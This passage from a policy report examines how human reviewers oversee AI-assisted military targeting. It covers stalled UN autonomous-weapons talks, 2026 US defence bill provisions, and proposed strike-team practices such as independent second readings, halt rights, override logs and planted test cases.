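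The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had unsuccessfully proposed formal treaty negotiations before the conference.

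The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. It regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate the month before.

A ban of this kind would preserve the chance for a person to look at a target and doubt its identification before a strike. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews's *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that such weapons also cannot recognise a surrender or "the value of hesitation".

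Even the treaty the Red Cross wants would probably not have changed any of the strikes from Uruzgan to Minab, because a person approved all of them. The treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they do not cover a list like Lavender's as long as an officer approves each name.

### What Congress has proposed

In 2026 several senators introduced bills on military AI, and both chambers included related provisions in their versions of the annual defence bill. Just Security compares them in detail. The table shows the most relevant measures and which steps they would help.

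| Measure | Main requirement | Step it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Train staff to question, override or disengage AI outputs, and record failures in a repository | Forming and stating a doubt |
| Senate defence bill, section 1653 | Keep a clear, accountable human chain of command | Changing the decision, since someone must answer for it |
| House defence bill, section 1502 | Set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | None during a strike, but it may prevent a repeat |
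| House defence bill, section 1524 | Extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets, with rules on intervention and traceability | Forming a doubt and changing the decision |
| Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Send uncertain or anomalous AI outputs to a person for further review | Forming a doubt and getting it to someone |

At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that records were out of date. If such a warning counted as an uncertain output, Gillibrand's rule would have required somebody to review the record again. The rule would not help with a wrong label that carried no warning.

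Section 1647 also requires "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines more fully than the directive defines "appropriate" judgement. A commander or operator must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, ensure that it is legal, and understand the weapon's operational context. The commander in Uruzgan could have stopped the helicopters at any time before they fired. But he did not know that the screener thought the vehicles were leaving, and the definition would not have required anyone to tell him.

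Just Security's main criticism is that none of the bills addresses how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, or the pace of operations. In a June court filing, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that US forces, with help from Maven and xAI's chatbot Grok, used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war.

Witnesses raised the same problem in Congress on 16 September, warning that human approval may not amount to control if AI works faster than people can verify its output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the commission could not ask those responsible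 how long reviewers had spent on each target in Iran. A week later, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported on a letter from Democratic lawmakers who feared that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

Both defence bills would also force disclosure of the Minab report. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. But the 30 days would not begin until the investigation ends, and the Pentagon maintains that it is still going on. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. The Senate version would also cover other investigations into civilian harm.

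None of this was law by late November. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate text was still the committee version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a joint version. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it.

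### Changes inside the strike team

Whatever Congress passes, much will depend on how strike teams work. Seven changes to their practices would address the failures in the earlier cases more directly than legislation would, though none would have addressed all of them.

In **an independent second reading**, another analyst would examine the video without seeing the first analyst's label or knowing what the commander expects. If each analyst answers a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 18 cases out of 100 and both be wrong in 1. The team can then look again at those 18 cases. With a single analyst, there would be 10 mistakes and no one would know which they were. At El Buur, someone who had not joined the argument over whether there were four or five men might have noticed the woman and child. A second reading in Kabul would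 probably not have cleared Ahmadi, because the video could not show what was inside the containers.

One proposal is **software that looks for reasons not to strike**. It would take a target's coordinates and search recent images, public maps, business listings and aid groups' registered routes. It could have found the school at Minab. It could also remind analysts of past mistakes. Just Security describes one from November 2023, when an Israeli missile near the Lebanese border killed a grandmother and three granddaughters who, like Ahmadi, had been handling water jugs. The program would not have helped at Barisha, because no map or register could show that three friends were driving home from an olive press. It should also distinguish "checked, nothing found" from "not checked", so that staff do not mistake a missing check for a clean result.

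A minimum review time of ten minutes would have given officers reviewing Lavender's list time to find out who was using a phone. It would have made no difference to the aid convoy in Gaza, which officers watched for much longer. Minimum times would mainly require more staff. If two analysts had each spent half an hour on each of the 2,000 targets in the Pentagon's 96-hour example, the reviews would have taken 2,000 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour daily shifts. Reviewers could also easily evade a minimum by leaving a file open, so they should have to record what evidence they examined.

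A rule could require analysts' reports to be **passed on word for word**. In Uruzgan, the air controller would then have heard "two children" without the "possible" that the pilot added. At El Buur, the rule would not have corrected the error, because the analysts had settled on four adult men before they reported. To limit radio traffic, a team could apply the rule only to messages about civilians and to disagreements over what a target is.

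**A right to halt a strike** would let an analyst stop it until the commander had heard the objection, whereas permission to speak up still leaves the analyst having to persuade someone. The team over Karama wanted to watch the building for a couple of hours, and a halt could have delayed the bomb until the families woke up. It would not have saved the people at Baghuz from the first bomb, because the analysts in Qatar did not know that a strike was coming. A halt could expire after a few minutes unless a commander extended it, so that one mistaken analyst could not block an attack indefinitely. Any exemption for self-defence would have to be narrow, because Talon Anvil called most of its strikes self-defence and a broad exemption could let such a unit avoid the rule most of the time.

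**Logs of overrides.** A log would record the software's label and score, the analyst's first judgement, any objection, and who overruled it. It would rarely stop the strike in progress. But Talon Anvil's teams changed every few months, and a log of pilots' refusals and analysts' objections would have shown each new team, and the generals above it, what had gone wrong before. A log of overrides alone would have had no entry for Sangin, where nobody overruled the analysts because nobody who could hold fire knew of their doubt.

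Supervisors would add **planted test cases**, invented targets with known errors, to the queue and count how many the reviewers caught. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way. If Lavender's list had included a few fictional rescue workers, supervisors would soon have seen that reviewers could not catch them by checking the target's sex. The method suits long lists of targets and would have been useless in Uruzgan, where the crew was watching one convoy. Invented targets must have no real coordinates, in case reviewers miss one.

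A small test can't establish that a reviewer rarely misses errors. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the reviewer catches all 100 in a larger test, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. Such tests would also make some of the Senate's proposals workable. Sen. Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow exceptions to its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if the weapons' error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. To apply that standard, the Pentagon would have to know how often trained operators are wrong.

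### Delay, missed threats and a faster enemy

All of these changes except the logs and tests could slow a strike down, and a delay can cost lives. Whether to wait depends on how likely a mistake is and what might happen in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that the target is genuine, *r* the chance that another look would reveal a mistake, and *d* the chance that a genuine target escapes or attacks during the delay. If *W* is the harm done by striking the wrong people and *M* the harm done by losing a genuine target, waiting does more good than harm when:

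(1 − p) × r × W > p × d × M

Suppose the target is 90 per cent likely to be genuine and another look would reveal half of all mistakes. For a fixed building, with a 1 per cent chance of losing the target by waiting, waiting is better unless losing the target would do more than five and a half times as much harm as hitting the wrong people. For a car that may be carrying a bomb to a crowded gate, the chance of losing the target might be 50 per cent, and waiting is better only if hitting the wrong people would do more than nine times as much harm as losing the target. The law also requires feasible precautions, so this calculation cannot settle the choice alone, but it shows why one waiting time cannot suit every target.

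The objection about an adversary's speed is strongest for defence against incoming weapons. Michael's example was an interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. No screener could usefully intervene in that time, and there would be few civilians to misidentify. Directive 3000.09 already lets weapons that defend bases, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks skip the senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.

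Hegseth makes the broader case for speed, saying in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In a war of movement, the side that decides first often has the advantage, and an enemy who learned the rules could try to trigger halts by placing civilians or false markings near its weapons. A commander therefore needs the power to end a halt, but should have to record the reason. Speed has little value, though, when the target is wrong. The missile that hit the school in Minab did nothing to weaken Iran's navy, and the building would still have been there if the strike had been delayed by a day.

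Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. Logs and planted cases could also help address that concern. If a team keeps catching the planted errors with shorter reviews, its commander has evidence for shortening them. If the team starts to miss the errors, the commander learns this from an invented target rather than a real strike.
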